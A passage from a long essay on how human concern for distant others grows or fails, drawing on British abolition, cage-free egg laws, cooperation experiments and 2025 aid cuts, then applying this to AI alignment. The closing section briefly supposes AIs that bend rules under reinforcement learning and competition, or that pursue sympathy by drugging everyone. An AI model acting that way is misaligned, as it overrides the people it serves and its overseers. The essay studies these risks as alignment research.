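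On Byrnes's model, planters could escape the discomfort of compassion by deciding that the people they enslaved hardly counted. People in Britain had less need of that excuse, but distance also protected them from the discomfort. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that people in Britain thought of the colonies as lying "beyond the line", where ordinary moral standards were looser. The *Brookes* print brought the suffering close to people whose income mostly did not depend on it, and who may therefore have been in the best position to feel compassion and act on it.

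### What argument added

Quaker reformers argued from beliefs that their community already held. Slavery required violence, which Quakers opposed as pacifists, and it brought wealth and pride to people who had promised to live simply and humbly. Quakers had no priesthood that could declare the objection unorthodox, so its supporters could keep raising it. Methodists reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Their leader, John Wesley, wrote in 1774 that it would be better to leave the sugar islands uncultivated than to farm them with slaves.

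This looks like Singer's escalator of reason, except that it stopped for long periods. London Quakers readily condemned slaveholding, which few of them practised, but refused when American Quakers asked them to lobby Parliament. Most of the ideas were old. Roman and medieval lawyers had called slavery contrary to nature, but for centuries nobody built a movement on that idea. According to Kaufmann and Pape, principled defences of slavery died out in Britain after a court ruling in 1772, yet there was no significant support for action until the 1780s.

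Argument probably did more to determine whose enslavement people objected to. Earlier opponents of slavery had mostly defended particular groups. Christians objected to the enslavement of Christians, Muslim revivalists in West Africa tried to stop the export of Muslims as slaves, and the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans. Compassion or loyalty could motivate any of these campaigns. To reject slavery everywhere, people needed a principle that covered strangers of any faith.

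### Markets, honour and the American war

In two 1985 articles, the historian Thomas Haskell argued that trade had changed people's sense of what they could be responsible for. Merchants had to keep promises to strangers and foresee the distant effects of their actions. Someone with these habits would find it harder to regard slavery as a misfortune that nobody could help, because a chain of purchases linked the sugar she bought to a plantation in Jamaica. Haskell did not claim that markets made people kinder, and he thought the same habits could also serve evil ends.

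Haskell's theory fits the popular boycott of slave-grown sugar well, but it has trouble with the Netherlands. The Dutch had been trading on credit across the world for at least as long as the British, yet Brown doubts that they would have produced an abolition movement without British pressure. Liverpool's slave merchants are also a difficulty for the theory, because they too were expert at anticipating the remote consequences of their actions. Haskell's mechanism could explain why people saw a connection with the enslaved, but not why they chose to act on it.

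Haskell was replying to David Brion Davis, a leading historian of slavery, who had argued that antislavery indirectly made wage labour and early capitalism look respectable. Davis later reviewed another explanation, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010), in The New York Review of Books. Appiah argued that moral arguments against duelling, foot-binding and slavery were familiar long before they had any effect, and that each practice ended when people came to see it as dishonourable.

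Appiah gives honour several roles in British abolition. Britons wanted their nation to deserve respect, and the new industrial towns competed to send the earliest or largest petitions. Workers felt that slavery degraded all manual labour, including their own. Davis thought Appiah's account filled part of the gap in earlier explanations, but he objected to making honour the only cause. He pointed to a revolution in religious feeling, and to charities and electoral reformers who had already shown people how to organise and petition.

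In *Moral Capital*, Brown (2006) explains how opposing slavery became honourable. In the years before American independence, colonists demanded their natural rights, and British writers called them hypocrites for owning slaves. The colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but their accusations made slavery, which people had taken for granted, into something shameful that someone could be blamed for. Opposing it could then be a sign of virtue.

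After Britain lost the American War of Independence, many prominent Britons wondered what had gone wrong with the empire, and antislavery became useful to groups with very different aims. Evangelicals hoped it would make piety fashionable. Thomas Clarkson, by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's account, wanted to make his name. Brown thinks every abolitionist except the Quaker writer Anthony Benezet had another purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition, but that they were still sincere.

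Honour still draws on the wish for approval, and national honour fits the tribal instincts hypothesis. But in the American South, men with a strong sense of honour owned slaves.

### Did slavery stop paying?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that none of these motives was decisive. He thought American independence had sent Britain's Caribbean colonies into irreversible decline, and that Britain, which was moving towards free trade, no longer wanted to support them economically.

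Seymour Drescher tested this claim against trade records in *Econocide* (1977) and found that the slave economy was growing when Parliament attacked it. British ships carried 52% of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. In the 35 years after abolition, their output fell by nearly 25%, while that of rival slave economies rose by more than 210%. Kaufmann and Pape describe Williams's decline thesis as discredited. Brown agrees that its crudest version has failed, but he thinks the wider connection between industrialisation and abolition needs more work, since the two happened in the same country at about the same time.

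### What abolition cost, and who wanted it

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign against the slave trade the most expensive international moral action in modern history. They estimate its average yearly cost to Britain between 1808 and 1867 as follows:

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
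| Slave trade and supplies for it | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Sugar shipping | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |

They put the total at 1.78%, although the items add up to 1.95%. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly from disease.

The government's spending and lost revenue come to only 0.22% of national income, close to the 0.23% that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Most of the rest is lost business, and the largest item is income from the slave trade itself. It is odd to call giving up that income a sacrifice, since Britain had no right to it, but other countries kept earning money from the trade.

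Kaufmann and Pape argue that the public knew that abolition was costing it money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. The compensation of 1833 was likely to require a 4% rise in taxes for ten years. But Brown thinks that signing a petition cost most people nothing. A loss spread over millions of people and several decades may indeed have meant little to each person who signed. Sugar prices were harder to ignore, and in 1846 Parliament gave up the extra duty on foreign sugar, which increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

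Kaufmann and Pape's most surprising conclusion is that abolitionists accepted high costs mainly to save England from corruption and God's judgement. The movement drew its main support from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England who faced legal discrimination for their faith. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of a single corrupt system, and the Church did own two slave plantations in Barbados. Many also believed that God punished whole nations. A Quaker pamphlet of 1783 warned that slavery would not go unpunished, and many people took the loss of America as a sign of God's anger. The abolitionists had little respect for African cultures and wanted the people they freed to become pious, obedient workers.

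This counts against the view that impartial concern drove the campaign, but it doesn't show that concern played no part. Dissenters already believed that slavery wronged people who had reason and souls, which is why they thought it angered God. Speakers in Parliament may also have warned of threats to England because they expected this to persuade members who cared little about Africans. As Davis observes, historians cannot measure what the leading abolitionists really felt.

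Before 1807 Wilberforce could usually count on about 30 committed supporters in the Commons, too few to pass a law on their own. Opponents mocked them as "the Saints". Kaufmann and Pape attribute the abolitionists' success to a "saintly logroll", in which politicians with other aims support a moral minority because they need legitimacy or votes. The new ministry of 1806 included several politicians who favoured abolition, one of the few things they could agree on. After the Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, and the main parties were only 4 to 16 points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857. Governments of either party therefore had good reason to seek Dissenters' support by keeping the patrols going.

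The abolition campaign gives some support to the view that concern shifts without growing. Radical leaders accused abolitionists of caring more about slaves in the Caribbean than about exploited workers at home, and Davis notes that Parliament seemed unmoved by the starving Irish or by orphans in the mills. But these people had been neglected before the campaign, and Africans did not gain at their expense. Colonialism is a better example of a loss, because later in the century European governments used the suppression of slavery to justify taking over much of Africa.

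### How far the enslaved forced the change

In 1791 the people enslaved in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began the only successful slave revolution in history. They freed themselves without relying on British sympathy. The effect of resistance by enslaved people on Parliament is harder to judge. Sinha reports that historians now give the Haitian Revolution a larger place in the history of abolition than Davis did, and that Davis came to think these historians exaggerated the influence of revolts.

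Resistance by enslaved people seems to have mattered more in 1833 than in 1807. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people, burned Methodist and Baptist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries. Many British voters belonged to those churches, and the reports disgusted them just before an election. In Cuba, by contrast, a revolt in 1844 led to harsher repression.

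Enslaved people had always run away and rebelled, so resistance alone can't explain why Britain acted when it did. The difference by 1831 was a large, organised movement that could publicise the planters' response and punish their allies at the polls.

### Could it have gone otherwise?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the end of slavery was not inevitable. He describes the late eighteenth century as a moment of plasticity, when values were unsettled and the choices of a few activists could affect the outcome. 80,000 Hours gives the main evidence for this view, which is that slavery existed in most civilisations but a lasting campaign to ban it started only once.

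That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Britain went on to spread abolition by diplomacy and force. Nobody can know whether the Dutch or the Brazilians would have started their own abolition movements by 1900 if Britain had left them alone. The long wait before 1787 suggests that such movements were rare in earlier societies, but it is much weaker evidence about industrial ones.

MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, but Wyman-McCarthy points out that the two attribute the contingency to different causes. Brown emphasises the unusual circumstances after the American war, and MacAskill emphasises activists' choices. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes had been very unlikely, but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he claims only that they were not inevitable. He also thinks legislation became far more likely once a movement existed, because campaigners could keep trying until the politics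 favoured them. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died as a child, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral pioneers such as Lay and never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution. It argues that revolution, war and payments to slaveholders did more to end slavery than changes in moral views. MacAskill does list enslaved rebels among those responsible, but Crooked Timber is right that he says little about force. Wyman-McCarthy writes that recent historians describe several overlapping movements, Black and white, with different methods. This makes it less likely that abolition depended entirely on one small group.

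### Necessary and sufficient causes

Sympathy, the idea of natural rights and slave resistance were all present for centuries without producing an abolition movement, so none of them can have been sufficient alone. Wealth and trade weren't sufficient either, because the richest countries in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply involved in slavery.

It is harder to show that any one cause was necessary, because Britain is a single case and nobody can rerun it with that cause removed. Horror at the suffering was probably necessary, since the campaigners' pictures and stories would have achieved little among people who felt none. A general principle was probably necessary too, because without one the campaign might have protected only Christians, as earlier campaigns had. Neither would have led to a law without politicians who had something to gain from it.

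The particular people and events look more replaceable. Brown thinks that without the Quakers, evangelicals whom planters prevented from preaching to the enslaved might have started their own campaign. He is less confident that a campaign would have started without the American war, because until then almost everyone in the empire with a public voice had benefited from keeping quiet about slavery.

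## Whether wide concern survives cost, competition and threat

Quakers turned against slavery in Pennsylvania but not in Barbados, where they had far more to lose. Sincere concern can fail when conditions get harder, so premise 4, that care is robust, needs its own test.

Four pressures can weaken people's concern for others in ordinary life. Helpers have to give something up, businesses that spend money on care have to compete with businesses that don't, groups come into conflict, and much harm happens out of sight of the people who pay for it. Concern for farm animals is under all of these pressures except group conflict, and the animals cannot resist, vote or complain.

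### Farming at the lowest price

Most people say they care about farm animals. In a European Commission survey published in 2023, 84% of respondents wanted better protection for farm animals in their own country, and about 60% said they would pay more for products from animals kept in better conditions. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies moral circle expansion, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, and three quarters said they usually bought products from animals treated humanely.

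That last answer can't be accurate for most of them. The same institute estimates that about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, which it identifies mainly by size. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals worldwide each year, roughly ten for every human, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. More than 70 billion of them are chickens. A laying hen in a standard American battery cage has about 430 square centimetres of space, less than the area of a sheet of letter paper.

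Optimization pressure, meaning sustained search or competition for better results on some goal, can push aside whatever the goal leaves out. Chickens raised for meat are an example. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported raising a 2005 commercial breed and a line not selected for growth since 1957 on the same feed. At eight weeks the birds from the 1957 line weighed 0.9 kilograms and the modern ones 4.2. Breeders got the fast growth and efficient use of feed they wanted, but the birds also became more prone to lameness and heart failure, which could happen without anyone disliking chickens.

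Competition also limits what a kind farmer can do. She can afford better conditions only if

p + m ≥ c

where p is the extra price buyers will pay for a dozen eggs, m is her usual profit on a dozen, and c is the extra cost of treating the hens better. Suppose more space adds 15 cents a dozen and her profit is 5 cents. Unless buyers pay at least 10 cents more, she loses money on every box. Competition tends to shrink m, so the hens' conditions come to depend on p, and the farmer's own feelings matter less and less.

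An average American eats about 280 eggs a year, roughly what one hen lays. If cage-free eggs cost a dollar more per dozen, a shopper could keep one hen out of a cage for only about $23 a year. Many people who would turn down an offer of $23 to keep a caged hen in their kitchen buy the cheaper eggs, so cost alone is a poor explanation. Shoppers see the price on the shelf but not the hen, which is in a closed shed far away. On Byrnes's model, a shopper who never thinks about the hen won't feel compassion for it.

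Some American states have made undercover filming on farms a crime, although courts have struck down several of these laws. Supporters of the laws presumably expected the footage to reduce sales. But visibility can't fully explain how much people care about the animals. Farm workers see them every day, as overseers saw enslaved people, and in the second Riverside study a film about factory farms made no detectable difference to students' opinions.

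Alternatively, people may never have cared very much about hens. They can express concern in a survey without giving anything up, and American adults would save one person rather than 100 pigs. If so, farming reflects a low starting level of concern, and competition explains less of how hens are treated. Cage laws help to separate the two explanations because they show what the same people do when a decision binds everyone.

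### What cage bans changed

In 2008, 63% of California's voters backed a measure against tight confinement of farm animals. Most eggs sold in the state at the time came from caged hens, so many people must have voted against the cages they were paying for. One ballot hardly ever decides the result, so they could have voted yes without expecting their own vote to raise egg prices. But the law took effect in 2015 and prices rose, and in 2018 Californians passed a stricter measure by almost the same margin. Apparently many of them were willing to pay for better conditions as long as everyone else paid too.

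A law of this kind adds c to every seller's costs, so a farmer who complies no longer loses customers to one who doesn't. It works fully only if it also covers imports. In 1999 Britain banned sow stalls, which are crates too narrow for a pregnant pig to turn around in, but shops could still sell pork from countries that used them. The British breeding herd shrank by around two fifths over the next decade, though disease and a strong pound also contributed. California's 2018 law avoids this problem by banning the sale of non-compliant eggs, pork and veal wherever the animals were raised, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 2023.

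Member states have complied with the European Union's ban on barren battery cages, but slowly. The EU agreed in 1999 to ban the cages from 2012. Thirteen member states missed the deadline, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Italy and Greece in 2014. The ban still allows larger "enriched" cages with a perch and a nest, which held roughly 40% of the EU's hens in 2023. After about 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, the European Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose phasing them out, but it missed that deadline.

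In the United States, the share of hens kept cage-free grew from about 5% in 2010 to about 40% by 2024. State laws account for part of this growth and company pledges for the rest. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, reported that companies had kept about 90% of the cage-free pledges due by 2023. But the coalition relies largely on what companies report, and the grocer Kroger weakened its 2025 pledge before the deadline.

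These laws restrict particular methods but don't limit how many animals are farmed. People slaughtered about 6.6 billion chickens in 1961 and now slaughter more than ten times as many each year. Concern for animals has led to some cages being enlarged or removed, but it has been far too weak to stop the number of animals kept in sheds from multiplying.

### Teammates and strangers after ISIS

In conflict, unlike in farming, the outsider may be dangerous. When the armed group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped ISIS. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Mousa tested whether playing football together could repair some of the damage to relations between the two groups.

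She recruited 42 amateur Christian teams in two northern cities for a two-month league and randomly assigned each team three extra players, either all Christian or all Muslim. ISIS had displaced the Muslim players too, and local Christian leaders supported the league, so conditions were about as favourable as they could be in such a place.

Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim on another team. They were 13 points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team the next season, and six months later they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week. About 15% of the mixed teams later recruited Muslim players from elsewhere.

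Mousa also measured how players behaved off the pitch. She invited them to a mixed dinner with dancing, gave each an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, and let them donate their $1 survey payment either to a church or to a charity serving both groups. Having Muslim teammates had an effect too small to distinguish from zero on all three measures. Players with Muslim teammates were also no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and no less likely to blame Muslim civilians for Christians' suffering. They did agree more strongly that dividing Iraqis by religion and ethnicity is arbitrary, so their views seem to have changed more about the general principle than about Muslim neighbours.

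Their tolerance extended beyond the three men on their own team, but mostly not beyond the league. As in the experiments on learned empathy, goodwill stayed close to the people who had earned it. Someone who comes to accept one Muslim may not come to accept Muslims in general.

The trip to Mosul may also have been too daunting. The city was a 40-minute drive away and frightening for people who had fled it, while voting for a sportsmanship award took little effort and no risk. This fits the theory that concern widens only once danger has receded. Mousa found one hopeful exception in an exploratory analysis. Players on mixed teams that reached the final did become more tolerant of Muslim strangers. Her sample was also small, so the study could have missed modest effects. Because the experiment began after the violence, it shows how hard concern is to rebuild but can't show how quickly it collapsed.

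### What strangers give up for one another

Personal cost is easier to study on its own in peacetime. Psychologists do this with social dilemmas, games in which each player does best by keeping their money but everyone does better if all contribute. Suppose four players each have $10, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a shared pot and divides it equally among them. A player who contributes a dollar gets 50 cents back, and the other three get 50 cents each.

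Yuan and colleagues (2022) combined 511 American studies of such games, with 63,342 participants, to see whether people had become less cooperative since 1956. Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* reports that the estimated rate of cooperation rose from 0.38 in 1956 to 0.46 in 2017. Paul Van Lange, one of the researchers, suggests that people in anonymous cities may gradually learn to treat strangers as they treat friends and acquaintances.

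The rise in cooperation is small and its shape is uncertain. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, the year of a study explains only about 2% of the variation in cooperation. In one analysis, cooperation rose until 1999 and showed no clear change afterwards. In another, which split the period into shorter stretches, there was no significant change in any of them.

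The rules of the game mattered much more. Cooperation was higher when players could communicate, by about 1.75 times the entire rise over 61 years. It was also higher when players could punish or reward one another. But people who played for real money cooperated about as much as those who played for imaginary sums, which is mildly encouraging, although few studies used imaginary sums.

Cooperation among strangers also rose in China. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined 254 studies from 1999 to 2019 and found a larger rise over a shorter period. Both countries became richer and more urban over the years studied, so the results are evidence against the fear that modern life reduces goodwill towards strangers.

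Public goods experiments are weaker evidence of robust care. Most of the participants were students playing for small stakes, with nothing to fear from one another. People can also contribute to a shared pot because it seems fair, or because they hope others will too, without caring much what happens to the others. Foreign aid is a better test because it involves far more money and its recipients cannot pay it back.

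### The aid cuts of 2025

The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest annual fall on record. Aid totaled $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of the donors' national income. Humanitarian aid fell by 35.8%, and direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa by 26.3%.

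Three quarters of the fall came from the United States, which cut its aid by 56.9%. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut theirs, and 26 of the 34 donors gave less than the year before. Eight gave more, including Spain, Sweden and Denmark.

The OECD's final figures are due in December 2026. Its *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, which would take aid to its lowest level since 2014. Cuts to health programmes are especially deep, with spending on malaria control projected to fall by as much as 59.6% between 2024 and 2026.

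Donors cut aid in 2025 even though their economies grew by 1.7%. In 2020 they had increased it by 4% while their economies shrank by 4.1%. The OECD calls the cuts policy choices and calculates that aid would rise by 1.4% in 2026 if donors kept giving the same share of income. It lists pressure on budgets, international tension and demands for defence spending among the reasons for the cuts. SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) also connects the shortfall to rearmament. A threat to the donors themselves therefore seems to have reduced aid, which the 2020 recession did not.

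Still, aid budgets are a crude measure of compassion. They include $23 billion that donors spent on refugees inside their own borders. Some aid also follows strategic interests. If aid from EU institutions is included, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. American aid fell 57% in a single year because a new government changed the policy, not because Americans became that much less compassionate. This suggests that the earlier level of aid had depended on laws, agencies and political habits as much as on public feeling. Those who credit institutions with widening concern would expect it to be vulnerable to such a change in government.

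### An argument for ordered concern

Some people don't think putting strangers last is a failure of care. In a Fox News interview in January 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, said it was a Christian concept that "you love your family, and then you love your neighbor", then your community and fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. He said the far left had inverted this order. When critics objected, he told them to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love", and said it was common sense that duties to one's children outweigh duties to a stranger thousands of miles away (Associated Press, 2025).

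The idea goes back to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. Its defenders say it ranks duties without excluding anyone. Word on Fire's *First, Love Locally* (2025), a sympathetic Catholic account, includes Vance's remark that putting fellow citizens first doesn't mean hating people from elsewhere. The Washington Examiner's *JD Vance, a Christian and student of philosophy* explains that Christians must love everyone, in the sense of desiring each person's good, but not everyone in the same way.

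Pope Francis disagreed. According to America Magazine, he said that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He pointed instead to the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger from another people, and to a fraternity open to all. Vance had been discussing immigration, but *The problem with JD Vance's theology of 'ordo amoris'* (Stephen J. Pope, 2025) also connects Vance's argument to the cancellation of American aid programmes.

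Both sides accept that everyone deserves love, and few on either side would deny that parents owe their own children something special. Mencius made much the same point against the Mohists. The practical disagreement is about how much should go to people further out, which a ranking doesn't determine. A country that gives away 1% of its income and one that gives 0.1% both put their own citizens first. The parable doesn't specify an amount either. Someone who accepts ordered love could therefore support or oppose the aid cuts.

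For premise 4, this means that when people spend less on strangers, either their care has given way under pressure or they are acting on a considered principle that strangers were never owed as much. To tell these apart, researchers need a case where people can state how much they want to leave for others and researchers can see whether they leave it.

### A resource left for later players

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units. Each player takes between 0 and 20. If together they take 50 or fewer, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five generations on average.

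Earlier players never see later players and can't be rewarded or punished by them, so a selfish player should always take 20. Even so, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10.

It didn't help much. Of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation, only four had been left intact. Two were intact in the third generation and none in the fourth. In most groups, a minority of players had emptied the pool. If three players take 10 and two take 20, the total is 70, so the first three players' restraint achieves nothing.

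In 20 other games, the five players voted on how much each person should take, and everyone received the median proposal, so three players who voted for 10 could overrule two who voted for 20. All 20 pools survived every generation.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each player independently shows restraint with probability q, and one greedy player is enough to empty the pool:

| Share of restrained players (q) | Chance that all five are restrained | Chance that at least three are |
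|---|---|---|
| 68%, as without voting | 15% | 81% |
| 88%, as with voting | 53% | 99% |

The future depends on the middle column without a vote and on the right column with one. The real games were slightly more forgiving, because a player who took very little could make up for one who took slightly too much.

The vote also changed behaviour, as the rise from 68% to 88% shows. Hauser and colleagues think that many people will sacrifice for the future only if others do too, and a binding vote means they won't be the only ones. Voting worked much less well when it bound only three of the five players. In computer simulations based on players' choices, 84% of pools survived 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5% under partial voting.

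Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the experiment with 415 people recruited online and a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups replenished their pools 16.7% of the time without a vote and 87.5% of the time with one. Some players knew the limit exactly, while others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. The researchers then used simulations to separate the vote's two effects, by applying the median rule to choices that players had made without expecting it:

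| Rule | Pools replenished, limit known | Pools replenished, limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each player takes what they chose | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| Median rule applied to the same choices | 32.8% | 55.8% |
| Players know beforehand that the median rule applies | 90.3% | 78.3% |

When players knew the limit, most of the 71-point improvement came from people choosing differently because the rule would bind everyone, and only about 14 points came from overruling greedy players. When the limit was uncertain, overruling greedy players accounted for most of the improvement.

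### Weak care, or care that needs protection?

The vote could not have saved the pools if most players had been selfish, because they would have voted to take everything. If only 30% of players had shown restraint, the median rule would have emptied about five pools in six. So most of Hauser's players were somewhat willing to leave things for strangers they would never see or meet, even with no one to thank or watch them. Fairness may explain this better than compassion, since the game gave players no one to feel sorry for.

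Whatever the motive, the restraint was often conditional. In the later experiment, only about half the players who knew the limit held back when there was no vote. The vote may have made people feel more responsible for the future, or it may have given confidence to those who already felt that way, a question raised on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog. We can't fully tell which from the experiments, but a person who holds back only when others must do the same is less committed than one who holds back regardless.

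Lowering the limit by ten units, so that each player had to give up two more, also reduced the chance that a pool survived by 14.6 percentage points, even under voting. In Balmford's version, the most anyone could earn from the pool was a dollar. A fishing fleet deciding whether to leave enough fish for 2050 has far more money at stake and can lobby against a catch limit.

California's egg law followed the same pattern outside the laboratory, with shoppers who had individually bought cheap eggs voting together to ban the cages. "Care that needs protection" describes such cases better, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because somebody has to create and maintain that protection. In the experiments, the researchers imposed the voting rule and no player could repeal it, whereas governments can repeal their own rules, as the aid cuts show. Hens and future people depend entirely on whether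 enough voters care about them.

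## What the human record implies for AI built on social drives

People may one day depend on far more capable AI systems, much as hens depend on people. If evolved drives can lead people to care about hens, similar drives might lead an AI to care about people. Several AI researchers find hope in the human case but draw different conclusions from it.

### Who draws the inference

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*) that developers should aim for AI that cares about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier to build than AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He pointed to human empathy for animals, which he admitted might be too limited, and suggested that it arises because people model others with the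 same brain circuits they use to model themselves.

That is close to Millidge's theory of empathy, which Byrnes disputes in *Against empathy-by-default*. An AI that felt for others by modelling them on itself would presumably feel more for other AIs than for humans. Patel added that there may eventually be trillions or quadrillions of AIs. If an AI weighted all sentient beings equally, eight billion people would have about 0.8% of the total weight in a world with a trillion AIs, and less than a thousandth of a percent in a world with a quadrillion. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He also said that people might dislike the results if a very powerful system pursued it single-mindedly, and that capping the power of the strongest systems would help.

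He has no explanation of how evolution made people care about their social standing, which no sense organ can detect. He considered the idea that genes mark a fixed place in the brain but rejected it because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. Byrnes's model of innate detectors and learned predictors is one attempt at an explanation.

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue more modestly that some learning process must turn crude innate rewards into lasting care, because most people come to love their families even though no gene can specify who their relatives are. They want researchers to work out how that process operates. One critic replied that people treat much weaker beings badly, so whatever makes them kind to each other probably won't work in a superintelligence. Defenders answered that aircraft can lift a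 ton using the same aerodynamics as birds, though no bird can. This argument is a good reason to study compassion, but nobody yet understands compassion as well as engineers understand lift.

Byrnes claims the least, since he treats human kindness only as proof that a kind mind can exist. Compassion interests him because he would expect reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it reward, to produce indifference.

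### Byrnes and Millidge on the source of wide compassion

In 2025, Byrnes and Millidge discussed what human morality implies for AI in the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Byrnes had argued that an AI would apply a concept such as human flourishing badly in new situations, because it would lack the drives that people consult when they apply it. Millidge doubted this, writing that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they get from human writing and from later training on a written set of principles.

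Millidge thinks people also learn most of the morality that matters for alignment from their culture. He accepts that culture grew partly out of social instincts, but thinks it also reflects arrangements that make cooperation benefit even selfish people, and deliberate reasoning that extends rough instincts into general principles. People who live with such a principle long enough can come to feel it. His example is the wide compassion of effective altruism, which he thinks hardly anyone felt before the eighteenth century.

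He also thought history made Byrnes's imaginary aliens unnecessary. Until the eighteenth century, he wrote, almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. Few people today object to eating meat, even though it causes suffering and its benefits are modest.

Millidge therefore said he would rather have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen human. He thought that alignment requires minds more saintly than any living person, and that developers should find a way to make a model feel the moral views that people have worked out in words. He still wanted researchers to reverse-engineer compassion, because it might show how anyone comes to feel for beings they will never meet.

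Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine, mostly because they are trained to imitate human text. But he said that language models absorb culture by predicting text, whereas people absorb it because their drives make them want to, especially from those they admire. He thought Millidge overstated how unnatural effective altruism is, since it draws mainly on compassion, just as other movements draw on other drives. He added that arrangements that make cooperation advantageous might be useful in a world of powerful AIs, but they wouldn't make an AI care about people if it didn't already.

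He also gave reasons to think the good behaviour of current models might not last. He expects a new kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation. Even if imitation remains, reinforcement learning will probably gain influence, and competition will favour AIs that are determined and willing to bend rules.

The history of abolition supports Millidge on one point, because seeing slaves suffer turned few planters against slavery. But the British campaign probably depended on compassion as well as principle.

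History can't show whether a morality learned from words could replace social drives, because nearly everyone who has ever followed a moral argument already had those drives. Language models may be the first to learn moral language without them. The human record also can't show whether the models' moral views survive heavy reinforcement learning, but experiments on the models could.

### Which drives to copy

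In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that the programmers of an AI that learns as the brain does, and behaves like a "ruthless sociopath", ask him for help. They can rewrite its reward function, the code that determines what it finds rewarding. He would start from human drives but leave out those an AI doesn't need, such as bloodlust and teenage angst.

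He would leave out spite but keep versions of two drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that one has the approval of people one likes or admires. In the formula for his model of compassion, leaving out spite means keeping F, the friend-or-enemy setting, permanently positive, so that another person's suffering is never rewarding. He isn't sure this would work without problems, because people seem to read one another's feelings by briefly simulating them, and an AI without spite might misread people who feel it.

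A powerful AI driven by sympathy alone would be dangerous. It might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, because that would make them feel good. In humans, the wish for approval works against such plans, since it leads people to respect what others want and to take pride in following norms.

Byrnes also revises his explanation of why he would refuse to destroy a planet of aliens for a bubble tea. He had emphasised a pause in learning that keeps compassion from fading when no other person is present. He now thinks such a pause would by itself produce things like phobias, and he gives more weight to the reward depending on what he believes about the aliens' happiness. To copy this, engineers would have to find the AI's concepts of human feelings inside its learned model and connect them to the reward function.

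### Two errors in an AI's moral circle

An AI with these drives could still be wrong about which beings belong in its moral circle. It might leave people out and care as little about their welfare as most humans care about the welfare of bacteria. Or it might include things that have no welfare, such as teddy bears, and spend resources on them that it could have spent on people.

Humans make both mistakes. Their innate detectors reliably lead them to care about family and not about bacteria, but individuals and cultures disagree about many beings in between. Someone may think of bees as little machines until her friends start to care about them.

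Byrnes speculates that adults in the ancient Near East once experienced lifelike images as alive, and that this gradually changed between about 1300 and 800 BC. That would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, part of what Gwern calls the narrowing of the circle was the correction of a perceptual mistake.

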